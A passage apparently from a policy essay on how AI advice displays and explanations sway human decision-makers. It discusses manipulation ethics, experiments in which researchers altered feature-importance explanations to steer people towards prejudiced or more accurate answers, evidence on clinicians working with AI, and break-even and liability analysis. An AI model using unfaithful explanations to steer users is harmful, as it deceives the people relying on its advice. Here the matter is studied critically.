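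Calling a display manipulative doesn't settle whether to ban it. Many philosophers hold that manipulation is presumptively wrong but that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. *Autonomy and online manipulation* adds that people can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. The law may also require more, since *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only with proof of harm.

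Li and Yin showed that altered explanations can easily steer people. Participants judged, for example, whether someone earned more than $50,000 or would reoffend. They saw an AI's recommendation and scores for how much each fact had counted towards it. Li and Yin used their model of human behaviour to find scores that would push people towards a chosen answer. They kept the recommendation the same and required the altered scores to support it overall.

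In one experiment, researchers altered explanations to steer people towards prejudiced answers, for example that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. This made people's errors significantly more unequal between groups in three of the four tasks. In another experiment, the researchers steered people towards a statistical combination of human and AI judgements, which significantly raised accuracy in three of the four tasks compared with two standard kinds of explanation.

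People rated the altered explanations about as useful and transparent as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice the changes, but each participant saw only one kind of explanation and so couldn't compare the two. The participants were also lay people, and a clinician might notice if the scores made no medical sense. *When AI Persuades* (2026) likewise found that users trusted misleading explanations almost as much as honest ones.

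These results complicate the case for a standard that requires reasons. The same technique produced prejudice in one experiment and better decisions in the other, and the explanations that helped most did not faithfully describe the model. A regulator who wants faithful explanations has to check them against the model, because neither users' ratings nor the accuracy of their decisions will show whether an explanation is faithful.

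### When the AI is better than the operator

Most proposed safeguards aim to make operators more careful about advice. If the AI is much better than they are, this can cost lives. With two possible answers and independent errors, a frame that makes operators accept the AI's answer in an extra share s of disagreements changes accuracy by

s·(q − h),

where q is the AI's accuracy and h the operator's. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and clinicians 85%, and a warning makes them reject its advice in an extra 20% of disagreements. Accuracy falls by 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, which is 20 more wrong decisions per 1,000 patients. If one in ten of those is fatal, the warning kills two people. Nobody would be likely to trace the deaths to the warning, because in each case a clinician would have exercised independent judgement.

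Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, who argue that parts of medicine are approaching the point where physicians make the AI's results worse. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. A review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

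Emanuel and his co-authors make some comparisons that overstate the AI's advantage. In one, the AI reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. One of them runs an AI health company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

The findings still seriously challenge standards that discourage reliance. But they average over whatever displays the researchers used, so they don't show that involving a person must always worsen the results of an AI that outperforms that person. Where the law or a hospital keeps a clinician in charge, the best display would lead the clinician to defer to the AI unless they have evidence it lacks.

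### What the break-even point leaves out

Complying with an AI improves decisions, on average, only when the AI is more accurate than its operator. As models improve, more of them will meet this condition, which will strengthen the case for commands, AI-first designs and confident wording. A rule that banned these forms because they did harm with weaker models could then do harm itself. A standard should therefore depend on current measurements of the AI and its operators.

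But average accuracy is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. The frame discussed earlier adds 5 points when the AI is right and takes away 15 when it is wrong. If the AI advises firing on an aircraft, an error caused by following wrong advice might do 1,000 times as much harm as an error that right advice prevents. The AI would then have to be right 15,000 times out of 15,005, or about 99.97% of the time, for the frame to break even. To show with 95% confidence that the AI was that accurate, testers would need about 9,000 cases without a single error. Few developers could run such a test under realistic conditions, so a strict limit on persuasive frames makes more sense for such actions than for routine ones.

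The calculation also holds the operator's skill fixed. Emanuel and his co-authors cite evidence that endoscopists who used AI became less proficient without it. If skill falls, the break-even point falls too, and the calculation then supports even more deference. A hospital could calculate correctly at every step and still end up with clinicians who can't tell when the software has failed. If clinicians regularly handled a sample of cases without AI, they would get practice and the hospital could see whether their skill was declining, but they would be somewhat less accurate on those cases.

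The break-even point also doesn't determine who should be responsible for the remaining errors. If a hospital chooses a display because it makes clinicians agree with the AI, their signatures become weaker evidence that they judged each case for themselves. The hospital and the manufacturer have then helped make those decisions, so it would be unfair to leave the clinicians with all the liability.
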